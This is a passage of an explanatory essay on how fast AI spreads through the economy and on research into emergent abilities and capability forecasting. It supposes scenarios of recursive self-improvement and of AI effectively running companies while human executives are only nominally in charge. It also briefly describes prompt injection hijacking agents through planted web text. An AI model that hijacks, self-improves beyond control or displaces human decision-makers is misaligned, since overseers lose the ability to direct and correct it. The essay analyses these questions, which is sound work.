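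| Stage | Example | How to measure it | What slows it down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Methods | Language models | Benchmarks | Researchers herding into the same ideas |
| Products | AI code editors | Trials with and without the product | Unreliability, the last mile of making a product work |
| Early adoption | People making simple apps with AI | Surveys | Learning time, safety |
| Adaptation | Software made to measure for each user | Economic statistics | Reorganising firms, changing laws and norms |

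Fast progress on benchmarks is progress in the top row only. Much can still go wrong in the row just below, as it did when the health-software company Epic sold hospitals a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. The tool looked accurate in internal tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and gave doctors many false alarms. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, so its test results partly reflected diagnoses that doctors had already made. Experiences like this make people cautious. Narayanan and Kapoor looked at about 50 uses of machine learning for decisions about people, such as predicting who is likely to commit a crime, and found that most still relied on decades-old statistical techniques.

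Learning from real use takes time too. AlphaZero, a program from Google DeepMind, learned chess in hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars improved through a similar loop, in which better driving allowed more realistic trips, which yielded better data. But this took over two decades, because letting cars learn by crashing would kill people. Many organisations also rely on knowledge that nobody has written down, so AI may have to learn it separately in each one.

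The last stage is the slowest, and its main precedent is the electric factory. A steam-powered factory had one massive engine that drove all the machines through shafts and belts. At first, owners replaced the steam engine with an electric one and left the rest alone. According to the BBC's *Why didn't electricity immediately change manufacturing?*, some invested heavily but didn't see the surge in productivity they expected. The surge came when owners realised that they could deliver power wherever they needed it, and so could arrange the factory in the order of the work. Workers in the new factories had more autonomy, so owners had to hire and train differently. The economic historian Paul David, whose work Narayanan and Kapoor rely on, estimated that nearly forty years passed between Thomas Edison's first central power station and a clear effect on the productivity statistics.

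According to Devine (1983), steam engines supplied about 80% of the power that drove machinery in American factories around 1900. By 1929, 45 years after their first use in a factory, electric motors supplied about 78%. Devine considered this perhaps the most rapid and complete of all shifts in energy use, even though it took a generation.

Whether AI is spreading faster than that depends on what one counts. The *Anthropic Economic Index report* (2025) says that 40% of American employees used AI at work, twice the share in 2023, and that AI reached in two years the level of adoption that took the internet about five. Narayanan and Kapoor prefer to count hours. By August 2024, 40% of American adults had used generative AI, but it took up only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. They think personal computers, which cost much more to try, may have spread faster after accounting for how much people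 used them. The hours figure is more than two years old and predates useful coding agents, so the share is almost certainly higher now, but it is still a better guide than a count of everyone who has ever used a chatbot.

A slow start doesn't show whether AI will later spread rapidly. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) points out that people who expect rapid diffusion can also cite electricity, because it transformed industry after decades of disappointing figures. They also argue that, although electric motors couldn't help factory owners rearrange their buildings, AI might help remove its own obstacles by adapting to each workplace and learning on the job.

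Narayanan and Kapoor predict that human work will change over decades, with no single moment when a large part of the economy becomes automated. They expect whatever AI takes over to become cheap, and people to move to tasks it can't yet do. More and more of those tasks would consist of specifying what AI should do and keeping it under control. In 2026 Narayanan compared the knowledge worker of the future to a crane operator, who decides where the load goes while the machine lifts it.

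### Programmers, radiologists and translators

Programming is the best early test of this prediction, because programmers took up agents sooner than most people. Narayanan told his audience in July 2026 that the data completely contradicted the idea that firms would need a tenth as many programmers if agents made each one ten times as productive. He said that in every case of supposed AI layoffs he and his colleagues had examined, the company was under financial pressure and used AI as a convenient excuse.

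Narayanan's explanation divides the job into deciding what to build, executing it, and delivering it. Delivery includes testing, maintenance and understanding the code well enough to answer for it. Execution, meaning coding and debugging, was only about a third of the work before AI. By Amdahl's law, if AI does that third instantly, the whole job goes 1 / (2/3) = 1.5 times as fast, not ten times. Narayanan also points out that software employment has grown by a factor of roughly 10,000 since programmers wrote machine code, while each wave of tools made them several times more productive.

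But the limit of 1.5 holds only while AI does none of the other two thirds of the work. In the port of Bun, copies of Claude and a test suite did much of the checking, so machines took over a good part of delivery. Narayanan says delivery isn't shrinking, which may still be true in most firms. The growth in employment also started when hardly anyone had a computer, so it is weak evidence about the next ten years.

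Radiology supports Narayanan's case better. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said that people should stop training radiologists because AI would outdo them within five years. There are now more radiologists than in 2016, and *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (Thompson, 2026) reports that their wages are rising too. Narayanan suggests that demand for scans grew as reading them became faster and cheaper.

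His evidence on translators is less consistent. In his July talk, he said their employment was "more or less stable", although AI almost matched them nearly a decade ago. But the 2025 essay listed translators and copywriters among the few occupations that had already seen substantial job losses. Both could be true if, say, freelancers lost work while staff translators kept theirs, but the talk doesn't address the discrepancy.

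Thompson also quotes the AI researcher François Chollet, who said that AI still needed supervision and could not yet do any job that existed in 2022 from start to finish, "not even translator or customer support associate". That is only partly reassuring, because AI can reduce the number of people in a job without doing all of it.

Most of this fits the gradual change that Narayanan and Kapoor expect. But job figures can't reveal much about an end game that starts inside an AI company, because employment in radiology could still look normal the month before.

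### Where electricity may be the wrong comparison

Ajeya Cotra, then an adviser at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, raised roughly this objection with Narayanan in April 2025, in a conversation titled *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?* She distinguished the date when AI replaces the last worker from the date of its first explosive consequences. Medicine and law can delay the replacement of the last worker for a very long time, she argued, but they can't slow down a company that uses AI mainly to build better AI, or a criminal who ignores regulation. Cotra thought the transition could take a few years and shock people outside the companies. Narayanan agreed that this was a key disagreement, and predicted that the effects on everyone else would be gradual whatever happened in the laboratories.

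*AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others published in the same month, describes such a course of events in detail. *Lab vs. Life* points out that superintelligence in this scenario emerges from a research laboratory in relative isolation, while for Narayanan and Kapoor progress depends on repeated feedback from use in the real world. Alexander replied to them at length and was surprised at how little they said about self-improvement, which was a crux for him. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they answered that a system can't overcome limits outside itself by improving its own design.

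Alexander also argued that human abilities are probably far from the best possible. Evolution on the savannah didn't select for accurate election forecasts, so he saw no reason to expect people to be close to perfect at them. Narayanan and Kapoor replied that people owe their abilities mainly to learning and tools, including AI. They think AI alone should be compared with people using AI.

*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a 2026 reply, disputes this comparison. If the human side always includes the latest AI, then every advance in AI counts as an advance for people, and AI can hardly win. After losing to Deep Blue, Kasparov promoted teams of humans and computers, and he was still defending them in 2017, years after the human had become useless. Narayanan and Kapoor accept the chess example but think that few tasks resemble chess. In the experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues collected, however,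 pairs of people and AI did worse on average than the better of the two alone, which suggests that people using AI are not automatically stronger than AI, even outside chess.

The reply also argues that slow adoption reflects the institutions adopting a technology, not the technology itself. A technology could take fifty years to spread and still be unlike anything before it. That seems right, and it means the two sides disagree less about jobs than one might think. The reply concedes that Narayanan and Kapoor are probably closer to the truth about whether the labour market will be unrecognisable in 2035. But it gives more reason to doubt the comparison with electricity than to expect an end game soon.

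Derek Thompson, a journalist, admires the case that AI is a normal technology and thinks it fits much of the evidence. In May 2026, three and a half years after ChatGPT appeared, American growth was average and unemployment was below 5%. But he also asks what would follow if the case were wrong. Cars changed the world, he writes, but "did not transform themselves into fighter jets and coronaviruses". Self-improvement is the one property for which electricity, cars and the internet provide no precedent. Thompson reports that Clark put the chance of recursive self-improvement in AI by 2028 at 60%.

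AI could also stop being a power tool gradually, at the speed of electrification. Cotra described a world in which human chief executives are only nominally in charge and have to let AI make the decisions, because every competitor does. Narayanan said that "we're definitely headed for that world", gradually and over decades, and compared holding out to running a company without the internet today. But an executive who can't overrule the AI without falling behind competitors is no longer guiding the work in any serious sense. By July 2026 Narayanan was calling a future in which AI owns and runs companies dystopian and wanted policy to prevent it, which is different from thinking it won't happen.

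### What would change their minds

In September 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that their thesis held even in the face of self-improvement, and that a breakthrough announced the next day should not make anyone more sceptical of it. But in the outline of a talk he gave in Seoul on 9 July 2026, Narayanan called the framework correct and useful "unless/until there's a discontinuity", and gave recursive self-improvement as an example of what might cause one. He added that he wasn't losing sleep over it, and that nothing a company achieved in a laboratory would suddenly put everyone out of work. These remarks limit the concession, but it still matters a good deal, because a framework that holds only until a discontinuity offers no reassurance that one isn't coming.

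Narayanan had been more specific when Cotra asked what he would think if, in 2025 or 2026, a fairly general personal assistant worked out of the box, sending emails and booking flights well enough that he would want to use it. He said this would "significantly change my evaluation". After GPT-4 came out in 2023, people had expected such agents within a week but had run into half a dozen barriers, including cost, unreliability and prompt injection, in which text planted on a web page, for example, hijacks the agent. If developers overcame all of them in a year or two, even for one application, he would want to understand how.

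Narayanan's own evidence suggests that the assistant did not yet exist in July 2026. His team measured whether agents succeed consistently, cope with small changes, know when they have failed and fail without doing lasting damage. Across models that three leading companies released over about 24 months, accuracy rose sharply but reliability rose by only five or ten percentage points. Narayanan concluded that an agent could be general, work unattended or be trusted when the stakes were high, and that it could combine any two of these but not all three. An assistant that spends its owner's money needs all three to some degree. His figures don't cover the stronger models released since.

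Programming came much closer to passing. Coding agents became reliable enough for daily use in November 2025, seven months after the interview, and by the following summer they had rewritten Bun. Narayanan could fairly answer that mistakes in code do little harm when tests catch them, and he had distinguished between minor and serious errors in the same conversation. But he had also said that one application would be enough to make him reconsider, and he doesn't return to the test in his July talk. It is hard to tell whether programming passed, partly because "well enough that you'd want to use it" has no scoring rule. He had told Cotra that he preferred broad predictions, which people judge against a range of evidence, to narrow yes-or-no questions, but nobody can say for certain when a broad prediction has failed.

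Narayanan and Kapoor made two narrower predictions: that AI would not do meaningfully better than trained people at forecasting events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* repeats both predictions, while *AI is Not Normal Technology* counts them among the claims that events have already falsified or soon will. Either prediction would be wrong if AI clearly beat trained people in a fair contest, which is a clearer test than the personal assistant.

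Narayanan also told Cotra that he would change his mind about a lot if AI companies were visibly deferring to AI across broad areas of their own work, with systems leading teams and moving significant sums of money. Cotra's test was how well the skills AI learns in games, code and simulations carry over to messier work. If they carry over poorly, AI has to learn each job from data about that job, and people get many chances to see trouble coming. Amodei allows in his essay that AI may advance far more slowly than he imagines, but he names no result that would show this. "A few years" from January 2026 is around 2030, and if he is right, waiting until then to find out would be too late.

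## Why new abilities are hard to predict

Waiting to find out would be less dangerous if developers could predict what their next model will be able to do. They can predict its average prediction error quite well, because that follows a scaling law, but its particular abilities are harder to predict. *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues, including Amodei and Clark, 2022) calls this combination paradoxical and compares it to the weather, which is harder to predict for one day than for a whole season.

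Addition is one example of an ability that improved sharply with model size. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, came in several sizes. Versions with fewer than 6 billion parameters answered less than 1% of three-digit addition problems correctly. The version with 13 billion answered 8% correctly, and the largest, with 175 billion, answered 80%. DeepMind's Gopher showed a similar pattern on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects where guessing scores 25%. Versions with fewer than 6 billion parameters scored below 30%, and the full model, with 280 billion, scored 60%.

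A smooth average loss can hide changes like these because each task contributes so little to it. Suppose one token in a million is a digit in the answer to a sum. A model that guesses among the ten digits has a loss of 2.3 on those tokens, which would fall to zero if it learned to always get them right. That would lower the average loss by about two millionths, too little to notice.

Addition is harmless, but Ganguli and colleagues warned that dangerous abilities could also appear in a large model after being absent from every smaller one its developer had tested. The developer might then release the model without knowing what it could do.

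A few months later, *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) gave a definition that many researchers adopted. An ability is emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller models' scores. Scores stay near chance over a wide range of model sizes and then climb steeply. The size at which this happened varied widely between abilities, and better training data might allow a smaller model to gain the same ability.

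The most instructive case is Word in Context, a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. GPT-3 did no better than chance, even at its largest size. Its developers suspected the design and suggested training a model of similar size that reads text in both directions. But Google later scaled up PaLM, which had the same basic design as GPT-3, to 540 billion parameters and it beat chance, so even GPT-3's developers had misjudged why their model failed.

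### How a steady gain can look like a jump

The following year, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that many of these jumps came from the way researchers scored the answers. Suppose an answer has ten tokens and a model gets each one right with probability p. If the mistakes are independent of one another, the model gets the whole answer right with probability p¹⁰:

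| Accuracy per token | Wrong tokens per answer, on average | Whole answers right |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5 | 0.1% |
| 0.7 | 3 | 3% |
| 0.9 | 1 | 35% |
| 0.95 | 0.5 | 60% |
| 0.99 | 0.1 | 90% |

Suppose an answer is ten tokens long, every token must be right, and errors are independent. Raising per-token accuracy from 0.5 to 0.7 then increases the share of fully correct answers by only about 3 points, while raising it from 0.7 to 0.9 adds 32 points. A researcher who scores only whole answers will see little progress for a long time and then a sudden jump, even though counting wrong tokens would show steady improvement. Small tests exaggerate the effect, because a model that gets 3% of answers right will score zero on a 50-question test more than a fifth of the time and appear unable to do the task.

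Schaeffer and colleagues checked this on GPT-3's multiplication and addition. When they counted wrong digits instead of right answers, the jump became a gradual slope. When they kept the original scoring but added many more questions, they could see that even the smallest models did better than chance. They also found that more than 92% of the emergent abilities reported on BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 tasks, appeared under just two all-or-nothing scores.

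"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" describes an experiment that deliberately produced an apparent emergent ability. In small networks that compress and reconstruct images, error fell smoothly as the networks grew. But when a reconstruction counted as a success only if its error was below a cutoff, the ability to reconstruct images seemed to appear suddenly.

This account convincingly explains the shape of some famous graphs, but it doesn't help much with predicting what a model will do. In his blog post *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities*, Wei pointed out that someone who asks for 15 + 23 wants 38, and that 37 is no more useful than −2.591, though it may be closer. He agreed that a smoother score would be very valuable if it let researchers predict when models would start getting whole answers right, but said he had seen no substantial evidence that it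 did. He wrote that OpenAI had predicted GPT-4's loss from models with about a thousandth of its computing power, but that some other behaviours were unpredictable even from models with half.

Some jumps also remain when researchers change the score. When Wei plotted loss for a task of turning phonetic symbols into ordinary spelling, the curve still had a large kink. Schaeffer and colleagues had already written that their paper did not rule out real emergent abilities, and that they were claiming only that researchers had created some of the reported ones.

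*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still describes the suddenness of emergent abilities as contested. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) treats a claim of emergence as stronger if the jump remains when the scoring method or prompt changes and when easy and hard questions are examined separately, and if somebody can find what changed inside the model. Until recently, hardly anyone had done the last of these checks.

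### Skills that arrive by luck

Most graphs of emergence show one model at each size, because large models are too expensive to train twice. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained small models hundreds of times. Models of the same size differed only in their seed, the number that determines a model's random starting parameters and the order in which it sees its data. The models learned to add numbers of up to 35 digits and were then tested on 40-digit numbers.

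At many sizes, some copies had learned a method that worked on longer numbers, others had not, and few were in between. As the models grew, the share of successful copies rose gradually. A laboratory that trained only one model per size might therefore see a jump, but the size at which it appeared would depend partly on luck. With other seeds, the same experiment gave a fairly straight line. The results still fell into two groups when Zhao and colleagues replaced the all-or-nothing score with a continuous one, so Schaeffer's argument can't explain the split.

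The researchers got a similar result with a real language model, the half-billion-parameter version of Alibaba's Qwen2.5. They made 80 copies, reset the top layer of each to different random values, and trained them further on a mixture of news and exam questions. When exam questions made up 5% of the mixture, most copies couldn't answer in the required format. At 10%, some copies could and others couldn't, and above 20% all of them could. This breakthrough was modest, because many of the successful copies had mainly learned the multiple-choice format and scored little better than guessing.

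In the addition experiment, whether any copy could learn the general method did change suddenly with size. Copies with a single layer never learned it, however wide they were. Above a certain minimum size, a few copies succeeded, though most did so only at much larger sizes. Training enough small models might therefore reveal an early success that a single run would miss, but nobody can afford 200 attempts at the size of a commercial model.

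In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied when abilities appear during training. They used Pythia, a family of openly available language models with copies saved throughout training. They compared five model sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with ten training runs of each size, each with a different random seed. In one test, the model saw a string of numbers, then the same string without its last number, and had to supply the missing number. For each run, they looked for the first saved copy that answered correctly.

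Some of the smaller models never learned the skill. All ten models at each of the two largest sizes learned it, but at widely different times, and larger models learned it earlier on average. The change was also sharp on a continuous measure, the probability that the model assigned to the right token. In the run that the researchers plotted, this probability stayed very low for much of training and then rose sharply between one saved copy and the next. Saved copies were at most 1,000 steps apart in a run of 143,000, so the change took less than 1% of the training.

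The jump came from a change in the models' attention. To predict a token, a language model draws on earlier tokens, and components called attention heads determine which ones. Before the jump, the relevant heads spread their attention almost evenly over the text. Afterwards, one head picked out the previous token and another picked out the matching place in the first copy of the string, and together they could do the task. To test whether this change caused the jump, Baherwani and colleagues took the attention patterns of up to 16 heads from just after the jump and imposed them on the version of the model from just before it. The earlier version could then do most of what the later one could, because everything else it needed was already in place.

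The researchers confirmed this on artificial puzzles where they knew the right attention pattern in advance. On a long version of one puzzle, models made no progress in 10,000 training steps. When the researchers nudged attention towards the right cells, the models began learning almost at once.

Earlier work also found abrupt changes during training. *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* (Kendiukhov, 2025) describes a 2022 analysis of 34 models by Olsson and colleagues. Every model with more than one layer changed abruptly fairly early in training, just as it formed the attention heads that copy patterns from earlier in a text. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports that several continuous measures of a small model, including word length and vocabulary, changed abruptly at the same time.

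These findings explain much of the original puzzle. If a model learns thousands of small skills, each suddenly and at a different time, its average error can fall smoothly even though no single skill improves smoothly. But nobody has yet shown that a model with hundreds of billions of parameters learns to plan an experiment this way. The Pythia models all had fewer than half a billion parameters, and repeating a string of numbers is a very simple skill.

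Baherwani and colleagues mostly tested one example at a time, because models suddenly learned to solve different examples of the same task at different points in training. A benchmark that averages over hundreds of examples would blur those jumps into what looks like a steady gain. All-or-nothing scoring can have the opposite effect and make a steady gain look sudden.

### What counts as emergence

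In *Large Language Models and Emergence*, Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025) object to how the word "emergence" is used for language models. They study complex systems, a field where the word had a meaning long before language models. It refers to a system that has organised itself so that a new and much simpler description predicts what it will do. For example, engineers can describe flowing water by its pressure and mass without following individual molecules. Emergence in this sense doesn't have to be sudden or surprising. A sudden change also doesn't have to be emergence, as when a computer program does nothing useful until somebody writes the last line and then works perfectly.

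On this view, a benchmark score alone can never establish emergence. Researchers have to look inside the model for compact representations that it actually uses. The attention patterns in the Pythia models are roughly the right type of evidence, although they show only a method for copying strings, which is far more limited than a theory of fluids. The critique also exposes a slight oddity in the usual definition, which calls an ability emergent if nobody could have predicted it. The word then describes the state of forecasting as much as the model, and a better forecasting method would make the ability stop being emergent.

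Krakauer and colleagues also distinguish capability from intelligence. A calculator has long been better than people at arithmetic, but it can't apply an idea from one problem to another. They reserve "intelligence" for doing more with less, and in 2025 they thought that language models had shown emergent capability at best. The distinction matters less to the power-tool view than one might expect, because chess programs made their human partners useless through capability alone.

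### Four kinds of surprise

So people who say that an ability "emerged" may be describing quite different events:

| Surprise | What changed | Example | What could have given warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| A jump in the model | The model learned a skill in a short stretch of training | Repeating a string of numbers | Looking inside the model, or training it many times |
| A jump made by the score | Slow progress became visible | GPT-3's four-digit addition | A finer score, or more questions |
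| An ability found after release | People found a better prompt, tool or setting | The adapted harness for ARC-AGI-3 | Trying harder before release |
| A steady gain that crosses a threshold of usefulness | People began to rely on the model | Coding agents in November 2025 | Knowing how good is good enough |

A single event can belong to more than one row. A jump caused by how a benchmark is scored and a threshold of usefulness often have the same mathematics, and differ only in whether anyone outside the benchmark cares about the threshold.

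A test before release gives only a minimum for what a model can do, because people may find more abilities later. Ganguli and colleagues noted that a language model accepts any text, so whole areas of competence can stay hidden until somebody types the right thing. Their example was AI Dungeon, a game whose developers had trained GPT-3 further for fantasy role-play. Players discovered that they could steer it to any subject, which gave them general access to GPT-3. By 2026 there were many more ways to find new abilities in a model. *Position* (2026), on predicting AI's effects on work, lists tool use, interface design and the software around agents among the things that improve performance without a bigger model. The two settings that tripled an OpenAI model's score on ARC-AGI-3 are an example.

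Thresholds of usefulness come from the same arithmetic as the ten-token answer, applied to work. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, asked how many steps a model can complete without a mistake. If each step succeeds with probability p, the number of steps H that it completes with probability s is

H = ln(s) / ln(p)

A model that gets 99% of steps right has an even chance of completing a task of about 69 steps without a mistake, while one that gets 99.9% right has the same chance on a task of about 693 steps. On a benchmark of single steps, that improvement would raise an already high score by only 0.9 percentage points.

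The formula assumes that mistakes are independent and that the model never corrects one, and neither is quite true. Sinha and colleagues gave models a list of words, each with a number attached, and had them keep a running total as the words came up. A model became more likely to make mistakes once its record contained earlier ones. Larger models had the same problem, but models that reasoned before answering did not. In September 2025, the best of these, GPT-5, could complete over 2,100 steps, and the runner-up, Claude 4 Sonnet, completed 432. Real agents can also run a test, notice a mistake and repair it.

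An invented example shows how this can change the person's role. A job has ten steps and takes a person an hour. An agent can attempt it, but the person needs 20 minutes to check the result and must do the whole job by hand if any step is wrong. If the agent gets 89% of steps right, using it takes about 61 minutes on average, which is slower than working without it. At 90%, the average is about 59 minutes, so one percentage point is enough to make the agent a slightly useful power tool. At 99%, the average falls to about 26 minutes.

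If an uncaught mistake takes ten hours to fix later, checking saves time only until the agent gets about 99.6% of steps right. As the agent improves, the person goes from doing the job to checking it to leaving it unchecked, without any sudden jump in the model's abilities.

How abruptly this happens depends on the work. In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) tested 41 language models on more than 6,000 kinds of text-based task from American jobs, and had people with experience of each job rate the answers from 1 to 9. A rating of 4 to 6 meant the answer helped but needed editing, and 7 or more meant a manager could use it as it was. The cutoff at 7 is close to the line between a power tool and something that does the work by itself.

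Mertens and colleagues found that AI's abilities improved more like a rising tide, gradually and across many tasks at once, than in "crashing waves". In crashing waves, models would go from nearly always failing to nearly always succeeding on one group of tasks after another. Instead, models' success rate was only about 6.6 percentage points lower on tasks that took people ten times as long. On tasks that took people an hour and a half, the best models' share of usable answers rose from about 60% in the second quarter of 2024 to over 70% in the third quarter of 2025.

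The same data can make progress look much faster when it is measured by task length. Doubling the length of a task lowered the success rate by only about two points, while success was rising by eight to ten points a year. So the length of task that models completed at a given success rate doubled every 2.7 months, although the failure rate was halving only every two to three years. Someone who follows the doublings and someone who uses the models at work could form very different but accurate impressions of how fast AI is advancing.

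But an average over thousands of tasks can hide jumps in individual ones. The tasks were also self-contained pieces of text, and the models predate the coding agents of November 2025. On METR's software tasks, success rates had fallen much more steeply as tasks got longer, so a moderate improvement could turn tasks across a range of lengths from mostly failures into mostly successes. That may be why programmers felt a sudden change while many other office workers did not.

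Thresholds of usefulness matter most for the power-tool view, because they determine when people stop guiding and checking the work. Abilities found after release come next, because a better harness can remove the need for a person without anyone training a new model, and the people who build it may not work for the developer. Jumps that come only from how a test is scored matter least, unless a company or government has tied a decision to that score.

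Jumps in the model are the hardest to rank. These are the jumps that worried Ganguli and colleagues, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* still says that even developers often find it hard to predict how and why models acquire new abilities. If AI research depended on one missing skill, a jump in that skill could begin an end game with very little notice. The evidence so far comes from tiny models and simple tasks, so nobody knows whether research judgement is one such skill or many small ones that arrive at different times.

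Thresholds of usefulness should be easier to predict, since the underlying improvement is gradual. But a forecaster needs to know both how fast the model is improving and where the threshold lies. The invented example gives both, but Willison called the line that coding agents crossed in November 2025 invisible, and programmers found it by using the agents.

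## Predicting an ability from smaller or half-trained models

A developer that has chosen an ability to predict and written a test for it can train small models first and extrapolate their scores to a larger one. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes the best-known attempt. OpenAI trained smaller models by the same method as GPT-4, with 1,000 to 10,000 times less computing power, and measured their loss on some of its own code that it had kept out of the training data. It then fitted a scaling law that predicts loss from the computing power used in training alone. Shortly after GPT-4's training began, OpenAI used this law to predict the model's final loss very accurately, without looking at any partial results.

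It also predicted a coding score. HumanEval is a set of problems that ask for short programs in the language Python, and a program passes if it works. OpenAI found that the pass rate Q roughly followed

−log Q = A / Cᵏ

with log Q averaged over a group of problems. Suppose k is 0.3 and a small model passes 1% of the time. Models with ten, a hundred, a thousand and ten thousand times the computing power would pass 10%, 31%, 56% and 75% of the time. But a model with a tenth of the computing power would pass only once in 10,000 attempts. The difficulty is in measuring that slow start.

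OpenAI set aside the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by how well smaller models did on them. It recorded its predictions before GPT-4 finished training. They were close for five groups, but GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest group. The method used only problems that every small model in the fit had solved at least once in a large number of attempts, so it made no forecast for problems that small models never solve, where a new ability would show up.

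OpenAI's example of an ability that remained hard to predict was Hindsight Neglect, a task that asks whether someone was right to take a bet. The answer depends on the odds, not on whether the bet paid off. But *Agentic Large Language Models* explains that in the worked examples the model sees first, every good bet wins and every bad bet loses. The test question might then describe a good bet that lost. Larger models had been doing worse at this task until GPT-4 reversed the trend, so extrapolating from the smaller models would have wrongly predicted a further decline.

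### Do benchmark scores follow a curve at all?

HumanEval may have been a favourable case. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found that scores on only 18 (39%) improved smoothly and predictably as loss fell. On the rest, scores jumped, got worse, went up and down, or showed no clear trend. Small details of the set-up also mattered. When two research groups tested their models on CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice quiz, only one group's scores rose smoothly, though their versions of the quiz differed in small ways, such as the number of answer options.

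Multiple-choice scores are also hard to predict because they depend on the probabilities that models give to wrong answers, according to *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024). Suppose a model gives the right option a probability of 40%. It gets the question right if the other three options have 30%, 20% and 10%, but wrong if one of them has 50%. Forecasting the score therefore requires predicting the probabilities of the wrong answers too, and loss measures only the probability of the right one.

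Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues at Apple (2025) were more optimistic. In *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, they ran 130 experiments with models of up to 17 billion parameters. They fitted a curve like OpenAI's directly from computing power to score, because predicting loss first and then the score compounds the errors of both steps. On twelve benchmarks, they predicted the scores of models trained with up to 6.7 times more computing power than any in the fit, and missed by two percentage points on average. Their largest miss was 5.6 points, on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

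These results conflict less than the papers' titles suggest. Krajewski and colleagues trained all their models in much the same way, chose popular benchmarks, and fitted the curve only to models that scored at least five points above chance. Lourie and colleagues reused other people's models and included tasks on which small models had made no progress. A developer can probably forecast a score on a task if its small models have already started to improve at it and the training method stays the same. Even then, an extrapolation of 6.7 times is short compared with the one made for GPT-4.

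### Putting many models on the same axes

Most researchers can't afford to train a series of models, but they can download other people's. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, used 77 public models from 21 families. Computing power is a poor measure of ability across families, because some developers get much more ability out of it than others. The researchers instead collected each model's scores on eight standard tests and looked for the few combinations of scores that accounted for most of the differences between models. One combination, roughly an average of all eight scores, explained nearly 80% of the variation. Adding one for reasoning and one for programming brought the total to about 97%.

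Each model then has a position on three axes, S₁, S₂ and S₃, and the predicted score on some harder test is

score = σ(β₁S₁ + β₂S₂ + β₃S₃ + α)

where σ is an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 1. Ruan and colleagues usually fitted the weights on 47 weaker models and tested them on 30 stronger ones. The forecasts were accurate for several tasks that Wei and colleagues had called emergent, such as unscrambling words. The researchers also published their formulas in May 2024 and checked them that September on 20 newer models, where they still worked. This is better evidence than a good fit to old data, since nobody could have adjusted the formulas to suit models that didn't exist yet.

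They also predicted GPT-4's performance as an agent from models that did much worse. But they held back only three results to test the predictions: GPT-4's and Claude 2's on one collection of agent tasks, and GPT-4's on another.

The main drawback is that a model's position on the axes comes from its own test scores, so the method predicts how an already trained model will do on a hard test from its results on easier ones. This is still useful when the hard test is expensive, which is why *PACE* (2026) uses cheap questions to estimate results on expensive agent benchmarks. But to predict how next year's model will do, a forecaster first has to guess its position.

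In *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) predicted models' scores from their release dates. They compared six methods on 38 models, fitting each method on older models and testing it on newer ones. The best method used the release date to predict a single measure of general ability, then used that measure to predict the score. Its typical error was about 8 points, compared with 12.5 for predicting the score directly from the date. For agents, they replaced the measure with ratings from Chatbot Arena, a website where people choose between two models' answers, because nearly every leading model had a rating.

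In February 2025, "Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities" predicted what share of the real programming problems in SWE-bench Verified AI agents would solve by January 2026. It forecast 54% with a simple harness, the software around the model, and 87% with the best ones. The 33-point gap is mostly due to the harness.

Pimpale and colleagues also expected agents to match an expert baseline on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, around December 2026. The 95% confidence interval ran from August 2025 to May 2033, so it rules out very little. They warned that their forecasts might be too low because most of the models in the fit came from before developers trained models to reason at length.

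### When every small model fails

Fitting a curve to models' scores can predict an ability only if some of those models already score above chance. If every existing model scores at chance, the ability might appear in the next model or never.

Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, got around this by giving weak models extra help. Fine-tuning is a short additional round of training on examples of a task. They found that it lets a weaker model start to succeed, and that the more examples it gets, the weaker the model can be. They took copies of a model with 3 billion parameters, saved at different points in its training, and fine-tuned each copy on various numbers of examples. They then described the score as

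score = B + A × max(E − L, 0)

where L is the copy's pretraining loss and B is roughly the score from guessing. E is the loss at which the ability appears, and it depends on the number of examples, D:

E(D) = k (log D)^α + c

Extending this second curve down to the few examples in an ordinary prompt gives the loss at which a model should be able to do the task without fine-tuning.

The researchers checked the method on four tests, using larger models that had already acquired the abilities. All four forecasts were accurate but didn't reach far ahead. On MMLU, an exam in 57 subjects, the method could predict the ability from models trained with 4.3 times less computing power than the first model to show it. The factor was 3.9 on GSM8K, and 2.3 and 1.9 on the other two tests. Snell and colleagues acknowledge that these gaps are far smaller than the thousandfold gap in the GPT-4 forecast, though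 that forecast was easier because small models already had the ability to some degree.

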